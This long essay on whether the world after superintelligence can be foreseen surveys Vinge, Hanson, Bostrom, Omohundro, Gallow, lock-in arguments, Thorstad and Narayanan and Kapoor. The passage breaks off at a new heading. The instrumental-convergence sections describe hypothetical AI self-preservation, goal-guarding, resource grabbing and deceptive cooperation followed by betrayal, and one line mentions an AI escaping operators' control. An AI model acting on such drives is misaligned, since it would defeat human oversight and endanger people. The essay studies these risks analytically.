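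Carrying out steps is also different from understanding them. A child can do long division by rote without knowing why it works. Very simple devices are Turing complete if they have unlimited memory, and nobody thinks they understand anything. Turing completeness therefore can't be what puts people on the right side of Hanson's line. His case is better without it, because he needs only the more modest claim that people can form a correct general description of a mind without following every step of its thinking, as they already do with each other.

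*Satori Before Singularity* argues that human cognition has a specific limitation that a greater-than-human AI might overcome, but still concludes, with qualifications, that people can imagine what such an AI would be like.

Hanson said that people could understand the concepts future minds might require if somebody explained them, and could also develop those concepts themselves. Only the second ability helps a forecaster now, because there is no superintelligence to do the explaining. Abstract thought lets people follow explanations of some things they couldn't have foreseen. Sullivan accepted this and wrote that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, but that Vinge was worried about something worse, being unable to imagine the possibilities at all. Sullivan thought people could imagine a great many, and that one of them might well come close to what happens, though nobody would know beforehand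 which one. That answers the novelist's problem, but it isn't yet prediction by Nielsen's definition, because it provides no reason to assign the possibilities unequal probabilities. Sullivan added that he and Hanson thought they could predict some boundary conditions, which would rule out some possibilities.

### A horizon that moves with the observer

Another contributor, Alexander Chislenko, wanted to replace the word "singularity" with "concept horizon." He wrote that every prediction has an observer, who estimates particular quantities for a certain time ahead, so the horizon depends on the observer. People reach it at different points, and it has an "ever-elusive position" because it recedes as they advance. Chislenko thought most people had already lost sight of where civilization was going, since nobody had a good model of how ideas, technology and society interacted to drive it.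 He expected change to outpace people without enhancements, while research groups with better tools might understand the whole system better than anyone before them.

In the September discussion, Michael Lorrey went further and said that the singularity is always in the future and that nobody will ever reach it. Den Otter (1998), replying under the heading *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, objected that superintelligence would emerge at a fixed time, perhaps thirty years away, and that this would be a real event. He granted that some people already find others' technology incomprehensible, but said that they all belong to one species, whereas a superintelligence would be like "a completely alien life form." The two positions are compatible, because an event can have a definite date even if some people can see further past it than others.

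Hutter, a computer scientist, distinguishes between outsiders, the ordinary humans who watch a singularity, and insiders, the software minds that take part in it. In one of his cases, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, which run a society of minds. At first the outsiders can record what goes on and study it in slow motion, though they fall further behind. The insiders may slow down to brief them, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount. Later the recording equipment can't keep up, and the outsiders can measure only coarse statistical properties. Hutter doubts that they would still connect what they see with intelligence.

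The speedup may be uneventful for the insiders. If their minds and their whole virtual world speed up equally, the only change they can notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. If they run a thousand times faster than people and can plan sensibly ten years ahead by their own clocks, their horizon is as far away as before for them, but less than four days away by the outsiders' clocks.

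Hutter also gives an argument that outsiders would see only noise. A software society would have good reasons to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks random because any remaining pattern could be compressed further. This is correct, but it concerns people who intercept the data without knowing how to decode it. Investigators who can't read the files on a computer may still know who owns the computer and how much electricity it uses. Hutter himself thinks some general aspects of such a society may be predictable. He also considers the possibility that intelligence has an upper limit and that people are already fairly close to it. If so, outsiders could understand a slowed-down recording for as long as they could make one. He doubts that people are so close to the limit, but can't rule it out.

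Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see a horizon. On September 19, in another message to the list, he gave two reasons for keeping his own word. First, "horizon" reminded him of past technological horizons, which people coped with through the "innate flexibility of the human mind," and he expected this change to be more like the one from chimpanzee to human. Second, he thought the word suggested that the same person persists throughout the change. He found it odd to describe a child as an embryo that has moved toward its horizon, and he expected minds made of shifting, distributed processes to strain the idea of a lasting self in the same way. He conceded that "horizon" had the advantage of implying that change continues.

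The embryo example illustrates a break in identity well, but not a break in foresight. The embryo foresees nothing, but a doctor can say with some confidence that in nine months there will be a baby with two arms who cannot speak. The doctor has seen other pregnancies, though, while nobody has seen a superintelligence before. So Vinge's second reason shows that people may not be able to count on remaining themselves as they move with the horizon, but it leaves open how much an observer who stays behind can foresee.

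### Two attempts to describe the other side

Kurzweil used the image of a horizon but was quite confident about what lies past it. In the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ calculations per second and that the civilization of 2099 would perform 10⁶⁰, and asked how anyone with such a brain could imagine what that civilization would think and do. He answered that physicists have reached conclusions about the inside of black holes without visiting one, and that people can similarly have "meaningful insights" into life after the singularity. In a later interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil*, he still found it "very hard to imagine" what multiplying human intelligence many millions of times by 2045 would be like. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he nevertheless explores life without the limits of biology and argues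 that people will transform the world profoundly for the better.

Most of these statements are about what future minds will be able to do. The ratio between 10⁶⁰ and a human brain, for example, doesn't depend on imagining what any of those minds would think. But the forecast that things will turn out much better depends on what powerful minds choose. The comparison with black holes doesn't support that forecast, because Kurzweil can't predict those choices with anything like the physicists' well-tested equations.

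Hanson tried to supply something of the kind in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book-length forecast of a world run by uploads, which he calls ems, short for emulations. He assumes that people learn to copy brains into software before they find another way to build human-level AI, and that the copies behave much like the originals. He applies standard results from economics, engineering, psychology and other fields. If an employer can copy a skilled worker for little more than the price of the hardware, the supply of workers grows until wages fall to about the cost of running an em. Employers prefer to copy the most productive people, so most ems descend from a few hundred humans. Ems who work together need fast communication, so they crowd into a few dense cities.

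In the 1998 symposium, the writer Mitchell Porter proposed listing the assumptions on which scenarios differ and drawing up a table with a cell for every combination of them. Vinge found the idea attractive and thought a science-fiction writer could find stories in almost every cell. *The Age of Em* describes one cell at great length. This makes it useful as a conditional forecast, but each added detail could be wrong even if the starting assumption comes true.

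The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, found the book's reasoning not very rigorous and dismissed as absurd its forecast of an economy that doubles every month or so. He also asked why most ems would not be copies of the most robot-like people available, humble workaholics who never complain. Here Caplan was using the same kind of economic reasoning as Hanson but expected a different society, so standard theory evidently narrows the possibilities less than the book's detail suggests.

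Hanson also chose a comparatively easy case. Ems are only weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, so knowledge about people still applies to them. Even so, he forecasts only the age of em itself, which he expects to last perhaps a year or two, and he doesn't claim to know what will replace it. A typical em, which he imagines thinking about a thousand times faster than a human, would experience that period as a thousand years or more.

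In 1998, after Vinge had restated his claim, Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and wrote that the main remaining issue was timing. Most thoughtful people, he said, would admit that they can hardly picture what their descendants might become in a billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that a comparable change could take only a few years. If foresight fades with the amount of change and not with the number of years, then Hanson's fog could thicken so quickly in calendar time that people would have trouble telling it from Vinge's wall.

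## The view that superintelligence makes some outcomes easier to predict

Vinge and Hanson disagreed about how foresight fails, but both expected superintelligence to make the future harder to predict. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it might make some outcomes easier to predict. A capable agent tends to achieve its goals, so someone who knows those goals may be able to predict the outcome, much as a beginner can expect a chess champion to win without being able to guess the moves.

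### Three ideas under one name

In his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium, Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things: extremely fast technical progress (*Verticality*), the arrival of minds far beyond the human level (*Superintelligence*), and a point past which people can foresee practically nothing (*Unpredictability*). Vinge seemed to expect all three. If the first two came true without the third, people could say either that no singularity had happened or that one had and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom thought this was only a question about words. But he was "not at all sure" that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two did, and he was sorry that people had built it into the definition.

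He also thought progress could become very fast without superintelligence. If people had machines that built things atom by atom, but no designers smarter than humans, he expected the design problems to be so large that it would take several years before such machines made most products. Vinge agreed that this would not be a singularity.

Bostrom took Unpredictability to mean that people know little about the later world and cannot find out more, which would leave them no reason to try to steer toward a good outcome. He offered two forecasts against it. If several independent superintelligences competed, some of their behavior should be predictable from economics. A superintelligence would also probably spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The second forecast contradicted Vinge, who had suggested that the sky looks empty because older civilizations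 have become too strange for anyone to interact with.

A year earlier, in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) was less sure about expansion. He thought that any civilization could get more of what it values by colonizing space, and that it would be extraordinary if none among billions ever tried. But he also considered that there might be a sound reason against colonizing, which every superintelligence would discover. All of them would then stay at home or keep out of sight. So even if superintelligences reliably reach the same conclusion, a forecaster still has to work out what it is.

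### The track hypothesis

In 1998, Bostrom suggested that people might predict the world after superintelligence in much more detail by finding out what its makers will want. He argued that because people will create the first superintelligence, they should be able to influence its values, and its technology will then give it great power to make the world fit those values. This method assumes that nobody makes a serious mistake.

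An *attractor*, in his terms, is the state of the world that contains as much as possible of some chosen value. A *track* is a course of development that leads to an attractor once events have entered it. The track hypothesis is that the future contains only a few tracks. Similarly, a hydrologist may know that a raindrop will end up in one of two lakes, even though she can't follow it down the mountainside.

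The 1997 paper gives the reasoning. Better technology increases people's power to get what they want, and better science helps them see what their actions will lead to. People will also learn to change their own desires, for example with drugs, so what they want to want will increasingly decide what they want. If influential agents hold only a few of these highest-level desires, the world has only a few places to go. Bostrom listed six candidates "out of the hat":

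- as much pleasure as possible
- the average of what people now want to want
- deep or religious experience
- reproduction
- practical assets such as safety and computing power
- annihilation, which could happen without anyone wanting it

If this is right, the distant future may be easier to predict than the near future. Bostrom later illustrated this in *The Future of Humanity* with the example of a traveler whose position an hour into a trip may be hard to guess, even though the destination is known.

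The assumption that there are only a few desires is doubtful. Bostrom left golf off his list because he assumed that people play it for fun and would give it up if they could get more fun from direct stimulation of the brain. Some surely would, but another argument in the same paper suggests that others would not. Bostrom imagined a machine with complete knowledge of itself and complete control over itself. If its goal is to feel pleasure, and its designers promise pleasure as a reward for solving a physics problem, it will switch on the pleasure and ignore the problem. A second machine, whose goal is to solve the problem, has no reason to do this, because feeling pleasure would not solve it. A golfer who wants to play well, and not just to feel as if he had, resembles the second machine. There may be many desires of that kind, and each could have its own attractor. Influential people who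 want different things may also compromise on a mixture that no single value would have produced.

Bostrom acknowledged other limits on prediction. Someone could know that a superintelligence will maximize pleasure but be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would do that, or what living in it would feel like. He granted that in this sense people might resemble Vinge's goldfish. A superintelligence might also, by accident, have values that nobody chose. He thought one that turned the universe into park benches was possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

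### Basic drives and three routes to prediction

The track hypothesis requires a forecaster to know the superintelligence's values. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, tried to predict how AI systems would behave without knowing their values. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives," or tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted." He predicted that systems that pursue goals will try to understand and improve themselves. Self-improving systems will try to make their goals precise as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how desirable it is. Almost all of them will then protect that function from changes, and also protect whatever they use to measure their success. They will try to avoid being harmed, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro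 concluded that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned this into a general account of how people might predict a superintelligence. It began with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, for example. People therefore cannot tell what an agent wants from its intelligence alone, but Bostrom described three ways to predict some of its behavior.

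The first is *design*. If programmers can give an agent a stable goal, they can predict that it will pursue that goal, and that a smarter agent will pursue it more resourcefully. The second is *inheritance*. An upload may keep the motives of the person whose brain it copies, even after someone makes it much more intelligent. Bostrom warned that the copying or the later improvements could corrupt those motives.

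The third way relies on reasons that agents with very different goals would share. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, some means help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five such means and found exceptions to all of them.

| Means | Why it helps with many goals | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
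| Survival | An agent that still exists can go on working toward its goal | An exact copy can carry on the work |
| Keeping the same final goals | A later self with other goals would work for something else | Others will only deal with an agent that adopts a new goal, such as keeping its promises |
| Better thinking | The agent makes fewer mistakes | Expert advice is available, or thinking costs too much |
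| Better technology | The same materials and energy produce more | Development costs more than the agent will gain |
| More resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any project | Rivals already hold everything within reach |

Even an agent with a modest goal might want a lot of resources. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check its count, and then to check that test. Each test would add less certainty than the one before, but if testing took nothing the agent cared about and it had nothing better to do, it would never stop. Bostrom similarly argued that an agent that cares only about its home planet would still have a use for the rest of the galaxy, because it could build computers and defenses there.

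Bostrom argued that the third way works better the more intelligent the agent is, because a smarter agent is more likely to notice what would help it. This reverses Vinge's reasoning. Bostrom did not think it made the agent's behavior easy to predict, since a superintelligence could pursue resources by methods nobody had thought of, perhaps using undiscovered physics. An explainer on the thesis from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, calls the behavior of superintelligent AIs only "slightly more predictable" as a result.

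The thesis also implies that an agent's past conduct can mislead observers. In one of Bostrom's examples, a superintelligence wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as that was the best way to get more decimals, and destroy them as soon as it expected to get more that way. An observer who knew its goal, and knew when its circumstances were about to change, would predict its behavior better than one who extrapolated from its record of cooperation. In 1998 Bostrom had treated unintended values as the result of a serious mistake, but by 2012 he thought it was probably technically easier to build an agent that cares only about pi than one that cares about human welfare. That makes it much riskier to forecast the future from what an AI's makers want.

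### What follows if the goals are random

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the convergence thesis with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represented those desires as a function that assigns a number to every way the world could be, and assumed that this function is chosen at random from all the possible ones. Then he asked whether a rational Sia would be more likely to make some choices than others.

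Gallow found that Sia would tend to preserve its desires, leave less up to chance and prefer choices that give it more choices later. He found no general tendency toward survival, better thinking, better technology or more resources, which are most of the tendencies that Bostrom listed.

A simplified example shows where such tendencies come from. Suppose we pick a random number between 0 and 1 for each outcome, independently of the others, to represent how much Sia likes it.

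- *More choices.* One door leads to outcome A, and another leads to a choice between B and C. Sia takes the second door unless A is its favorite of the three, so it takes the second door two times out of three.
- *Less chance.* Sia can have A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D. An average of two random numbers is seldom very high, so the coin toss is the best option only 29% of the time, against 35% each for A and B.
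- *The same desires.* Sia will later choose between two outcomes. If it keeps its present desires, it will pick the one it now prefers. If someone replaces them with random ones, it will pick that outcome only half the time.

None of these calculations depends on what the outcomes are. But a door with more choices behind it doesn't necessarily have more money or computers behind it.

Gallow also found a gap in the usual argument. Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing, and only whether it is worth pursuing bears on what an agent will do. A billion dollars might help Gallow with his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. Similarly, if Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, any time it spends improving its mind or collecting resources will delay the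 delivery.

Some people reply that resources would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says that Sia's costs are low has already assumed something about its desires. I think he is only partly right. An agent's intelligence does not determine what it minds, but its technology does determine how much energy and time a project takes. Bostrom's best argument for expansion relies on technology in this way, since launching a single self-copying probe could eventually settle a large part of the observable universe. An agent would need some specific objection to decide against launching one.

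A defender of Bostrom can also object that resources such as a power station matter because of what their owner can do next. Gallow's model gives Sia no special reason to take over a power station if it treats doing so as just another outcome with a random value. Once the model includes the later choices, Gallow's own result about keeping options open may favor taking it. He accepts that acquiring resources and keeping options open can overlap in particular decisions, and he says he knows no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions a superintelligence might face. The disagreement therefore depends largely on what situations such an agent would be in, which decision theory cannot settle.

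The assumption of random desires is questionable too. Most of the functions in Gallow's model would look like gibberish to a person, since moving one atom can change how they rank two worlds. Developers train AI systems to do particular kinds of work, such as proving theorems or making money, and more computing power helps with a lot of that work. Gallow thinks it is fair to doubt that an AI's desires would be random, but he grants the assumption for the sake of argument because Bostrom's case for worry relies on something like it. If goals are less random, convergence could be stronger than he found, and people might also be better able to predict an AI's behavior from its design.

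Gallow mainly asks whether superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe, and he concludes that convergence supports this weakly at best. His result is more encouraging for foresight, because he derives unequal probabilities even for an agent whose desires are completely unknown, and Nielsen's definition of "predictable" requires only unequal probabilities.

### Lock-in

Agents that preserve their goals might also cause *lock-in*, a state in which some feature of the world, such as its rulers or its values, stays fixed for a very long time. Bostrom described an early version of this idea in 1997, in a story that he called somewhat ludicrous. In it, one of two religions, A or B, arises in every civilization like ours, with about equal chances. The religion uses new technology, such as brain implants, to keep its followers and convert everyone else. It takes over the earth and then fills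 space with whatever it values most, perhaps giant centrifuges that spin trillions of copies of a hymn. An observer at the start could confidently predict the centrifuges but would have only about an even chance of guessing which religion's hymn they would spin.

Human institutions have so far been much less stable than that. Rulers die, their successors want other things, and later generations reinterpret founding documents. The risks also add up over time. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need to keep its risk of collapse or fundamental change below about 1 in 14,000 per century.

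In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could make such stability possible. Digital information doesn't have to decay, because machines can compare copies and correct the differences. If each copy of a bit independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between checks, a machine that keeps three copies and uses the majority value will get the bit wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it will do so about once in a hundred million.

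An institution could store its founders' goals in this way, along with the AI systems that carry them out. It could compare the working systems with the stored originals and restore any that had drifted. If a rule was unclear in a new situation, the institution could consult an AI that understood the founders well, or even an upload of a founder. Keeping copies in many places would protect it against local disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could probably pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

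The arithmetic of copying is sound, but it assumes that errors are independent. A faulty update that reaches every copy at once defeats the majority vote, and so does an intruder who controls the checking. Preserving a text is also easier than preserving what people do with it. Two perfect copies of the same AI might reach different conclusions after a thousand years of different experiences, and resetting them would erase what they had learned. The founders would also need AI systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. So the argument is better support for the claim that lock-in is possible than for the claim that it will happen. William MacAskill (2025) goes further in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, arguing that events this century have a fair chance of shaping the very long-term future through such mechanisms.

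If lock-in does happen, whatever is locked in becomes much easier to predict, because the best forecast is that it will stay as it is. The winner may be close to unpredictable beforehand, since a close election or a small technical lead might decide who sets the terms for the next million years. Even then, a forecaster can predict that some set of values will win and last. This gives people a reason to care about who is in control at the time and whether anyone can reverse the outcome.

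### What no mind can do

All of these forecasts depend on what superintelligent agents want. Michael Nielsen's comment in the 1998 symposium suggested avoiding that question by working out what such agents cannot do. People often told him that predictions were pointless because superintelligence would make possible anything the laws of physics allow. He replied that even if this were true, people would still have a lot to do, because they don't know very well what the laws of physics allow.

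One of Nielsen's examples was Einstein's special theory of relativity. It implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, which Nielsen took as a strong reason, though not a proof, to think that faster-than-light signals are impossible. If he is right, a ruler on Earth could not learn of a revolt at the nearest star beyond the sun and respond in less than eight years, because light takes more than four years to travel each way. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person, that would feel like eight million years. Anyone who wants to lock in a policy across several stars would therefore have to send trusted copies of the government ahead.

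Another example is the *no-cloning theorem* of 1982. Two groups of researchers proved that quantum mechanics does not allow a device that can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. They used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people can discover new limits without new physics. Cryptographers rely on this theorem to protect secret keys. If two people exchange a key encoded in quantum states, an eavesdropper cannot copy the states without disturbing some of them, which the two can detect. A superintelligence could still bribe one of them or exploit a fault in the equipment, but as long as quantum mechanics is correct, it could not secretly make perfect copies of the states as they passed.

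Nielsen's boldest example came from computer science, and he overstated it. He wrote that people had proved that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and finding its output is easy if you have the whole diagram, since you can go through it gate by gate. The succinct version gives you only a short set of rules for working out what any gate does and what it connects to. Rules that fit on a page can describe a circuit with 2³⁰⁰ gates. Even the civilization that Kurzweil imagined for 2099, with 10⁶⁰ calculations per second, would need trillions of times the age of the universe to go through them all.

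Theorists have proved that, for ordinary computers, no efficient shortcut works in general. Succinct Circuit Value is among the hardest problems in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. The *time hierarchy theorem* shows that some problems in EXP have no efficient solution, so Succinct Circuit Value can't have one either, because an efficient solution to it would yield one for every problem in EXP.

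The proof does not carry over to quantum computers. An ordinary computer with a modest amount of memory can, given enough time, solve any problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently. To rule out an efficient quantum method this way, theorists would also have to prove that some problems in EXP need more memory than that. Most theorists believed this when Nielsen wrote, but nobody had proved it. Nobody had even ruled out an efficient method for ordinary computers that make random choices. So Nielsen was probably right about quantum computers, but he described a conjecture as a theorem.

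Vinge had suggested that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if people could state it and measure success objectively, and he accepted that Nielsen had found good counterexamples. But the proved counterexamples are narrower than they may sound. The theorem about ordinary computers concerns how the work required grows as the problem gets larger, so it rules out a fast general method but not a clever solution to a particular case.

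The difference between a theorem and a conjecture became important in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any set of answers satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three yes-or-no variables. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Computer scientists knew much better methods, but all took exponential time in the worst case. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was the conjecture that, for some fixed number *c* greater than zero, every method needs at least about 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest cases. Researchers relied on it for many other results about which problems are hard.

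On October 26, OpenAI released work in which its AI refuted the hypothesis (The New York Times, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*, 2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the work came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) gave its own refutation and reported that one of the company's models had found the core algorithm without human input. The exponent in the new running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*, but an algorithm with such a running time can still be far too slow to use. The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, which is in effect the question of whether 3-SAT has an efficient solution.

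A forecaster who in September 2026 listed the Exponential Time Hypothesis among the constraints on any future mind would have been proved wrong within weeks, when the AI showed that the limit had never existed. Experts had believed the hypothesis largely because they had looked for a faster method for decades without finding one, and a smarter or more persistent searcher can overturn that kind of evidence. The time hierarchy theorem has been proved, so it does not depend on how hard anyone has looked.

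## The view that progress will slow before any horizon is reached

Vinge, Hanson and Bostrom disagreed about what people can know in advance about a world with superintelligence, but all three were willing to suppose that such a world might arrive quickly. Other writers doubt this. Some think machines will improve much more slowly than I. J. Good expected. Others think society will take time to absorb the improvements, however quickly laboratories make them. In either case, people could revise their forecasts as the change happened, and foresight would not fail at any particular date.

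### Friction

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, wrote in a very short comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term," explaining that nothing works perfectly. For example, in the simplest equation for a child's swing without friction, well-timed pushes send the swing higher forever, but adding any friction makes it settle at a finite height.

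Benford expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity and barely notice it. He thought power failures, glitches and the anger of everyone left behind would hold up any small group that raced ahead. He accepted that such a group's ideas might pass beyond other people's horizon, but thought it would still have to deal with the rest of humanity to command physical power.

Taken as mathematics, Benford's maxim is too strong. The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, include viscosity, the friction inside a fluid. For decades mathematicians did not know whether viscosity always keeps the fluid's speed finite. In 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by its AI agents, that it does not. A smooth outside force can make the speed infinite, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Friction prevents a blow-up only if it keeps up with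 whatever it resists. Even without a blow-up, a swing with very little friction can go high enough to throw the child off. Benford's point therefore depends on how strong society's resistance is and whether it grows along with the machines' abilities.

Max More, a philosopher who helped found the transhumanist movement, described that resistance in more detail at the same symposium. He had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he questioned whether much greater intelligence would quickly follow. He pointed out that humans already had human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists had not managed to use it to make anyone much smarter. A human mind running at high speed would still have to wait for the results of experiments. He thought that a few such minds would make little difference to the world, and that millions of them working together would bring "impressively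 swift improvements" without a radical break.

He also thought that even a sudden leap in intelligence would affect the world gradually, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of companies and institutions, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. More's example was the computer. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganize their work around them.

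More allowed two exceptions. Physical change could come quickly if advanced robots, and machines that build things atom by atom, existed before superintelligence did. "Purely ratiocinative advances," which require only reasoning, might also be less constrained, an exception that became very important in 2026.

### Whether good ideas run out

Hanson, an economist, expected slower progress for a different reason. Faster or smarter minds would make some kinds of production cheaper, and output would jump once, but it wouldn't grow faster every year afterward. He also expected designers to make the easiest improvements first. Computers had been making chip engineers more productive for decades, but chips had not begun to improve faster, because designing them had also become harder.

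The philosopher David Thorstad develops this into a full argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, where he disputes the idea that an intelligence explosion will carry machines orders of magnitude beyond people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth afterwards. He considers the claim that such growth will happen extraordinary, so he thinks its defenders need unusually good evidence and must show more than that it is physically possible.

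Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty is in the problems themselves, so artificial researchers would face it too.

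He adds that the slowest part of a process limits its speed. If machines eliminate nine hours of a ten-hour job, the job still takes an hour. Improving AI requires mines, factories and power plants as well as ideas, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Chips are also approaching physical limits, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

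In the example of the ten-hour job, the speedup can't exceed a factor of ten. Even so, if AI research went ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. That is far short of an explosion to infinity, but it would considerably reduce how far ahead most people can predict.

### What defenders of an explosion can reply

Thorstad examines two philosophers who defend the hypothesis. David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing important, even though the difference in ability between them was fairly small. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent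 than he was, yet they did not design computers.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that the speed of a system's improvement equals the design effort put into it divided by its resistance to improvement. He gave several reasons to expect low resistance. Once people have made one upload, they can quickly simplify it or add others. An AI can read a whole library or run on more hardware, and it might be missing only a single insight. Thorstad finds the uploads, the library and the hardware plausible as sources of improvement, but sees no reason why they should lead to an explosion. He thinks the suggestion that only one insight is missing merely restates the hope of an explosion. Bostrom also drew on Moore's law, asking readers to suppose that capacity had doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, but effort had in fact increased eighteenfold.

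But the same figure gives defenders a better argument than the one Thorstad refutes. Effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years and about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. Human researchers are slow to train, but a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow. Suppose that every doubling of the machines' ability also doubles the research they do in a year. Progress would then slow if each doubling took three times as much research as the last, but it would speed up if each took only 14 percent more. Thorstad notes that diminishing returns concern how much a given amount of research yields, so his evidence from drugs and chips doesn't settle how much research machines could supply.

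Thorstad's best answer is that doubling the hardware does not double the intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

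For chess and Go, however, whether progress is linear depends on the scale. The survey used Elo ratings, on which every 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Both sides need to know how much better the program would be at designing AI, and neither Elo points nor odds measure that.

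Some of Thorstad's evidence is also dated. He suggested that algorithms might already be close to the best achievable, since computer scientists had worked on them for so long. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient every year. The new method for 3-SAT in October 2026 also showed that researchers can miss a large theoretical improvement for decades. His point about factories and power plants holds up better, because these still have to be built even when algorithms improve.

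### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly even if the technology improves very fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They predict that it will transform the economy and society over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds.

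In a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages and illustrates them with one example. Researchers invent the language model, companies use it to build a code editor, some individuals start making simple apps with the editor, and much later, people adapt to a world in which software is extremely personalized. More computing power speeds up the early stages most. The later ones depend on people learning new habits and on organizations and laws changing. According to a review of the essay at Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, buying more chips cannot speed up those steps.

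*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), a follow-up published that September, gave the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious. It also warned against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day.

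The guide also answers Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Alexander was surprised that the original essay hardly mentioned AI systems improving themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system and can't be removed by improving its design. They concede in a note that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does improve itself.

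How much outside obstacles slow AI depends on who faces them. A hospital that wants to use an AI for diagnosis has to satisfy regulators and insurers. A government in an arms race may waive its own rules, and an AI that had escaped its operators' control would not seek approval, though both would still have to wait for factories. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external," and call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction." Their forecast therefore depends partly on people choosing to keep those limits in place.

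Narayanan and Kapoor think technical progress is more predictable than the social effects of AI. They say those effects are "anyone's guess" three to five years ahead, even if the technology stops improving. Most observers did not foresee that people would form attachments to AI companions, or that chatbots' flattery would feed some users' delusions. Many had predicted that AI would soon be manipulating elections, which had not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote. Von Neumann made a similar point in 1955 about the effects of ordinary inventions. Slow adoption doesn't let people foresee surprises, but it gives them time to notice and respond, which is why the two favor policies that can adapt.

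They also accept a prediction horizon of their own. Their essay describes a world with much more advanced AI than today's, but they say of what comes after it, "We do not know." They argue that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict computers. But they expect people to see further once the world they describe has arrived.

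### Capability and output in 2026

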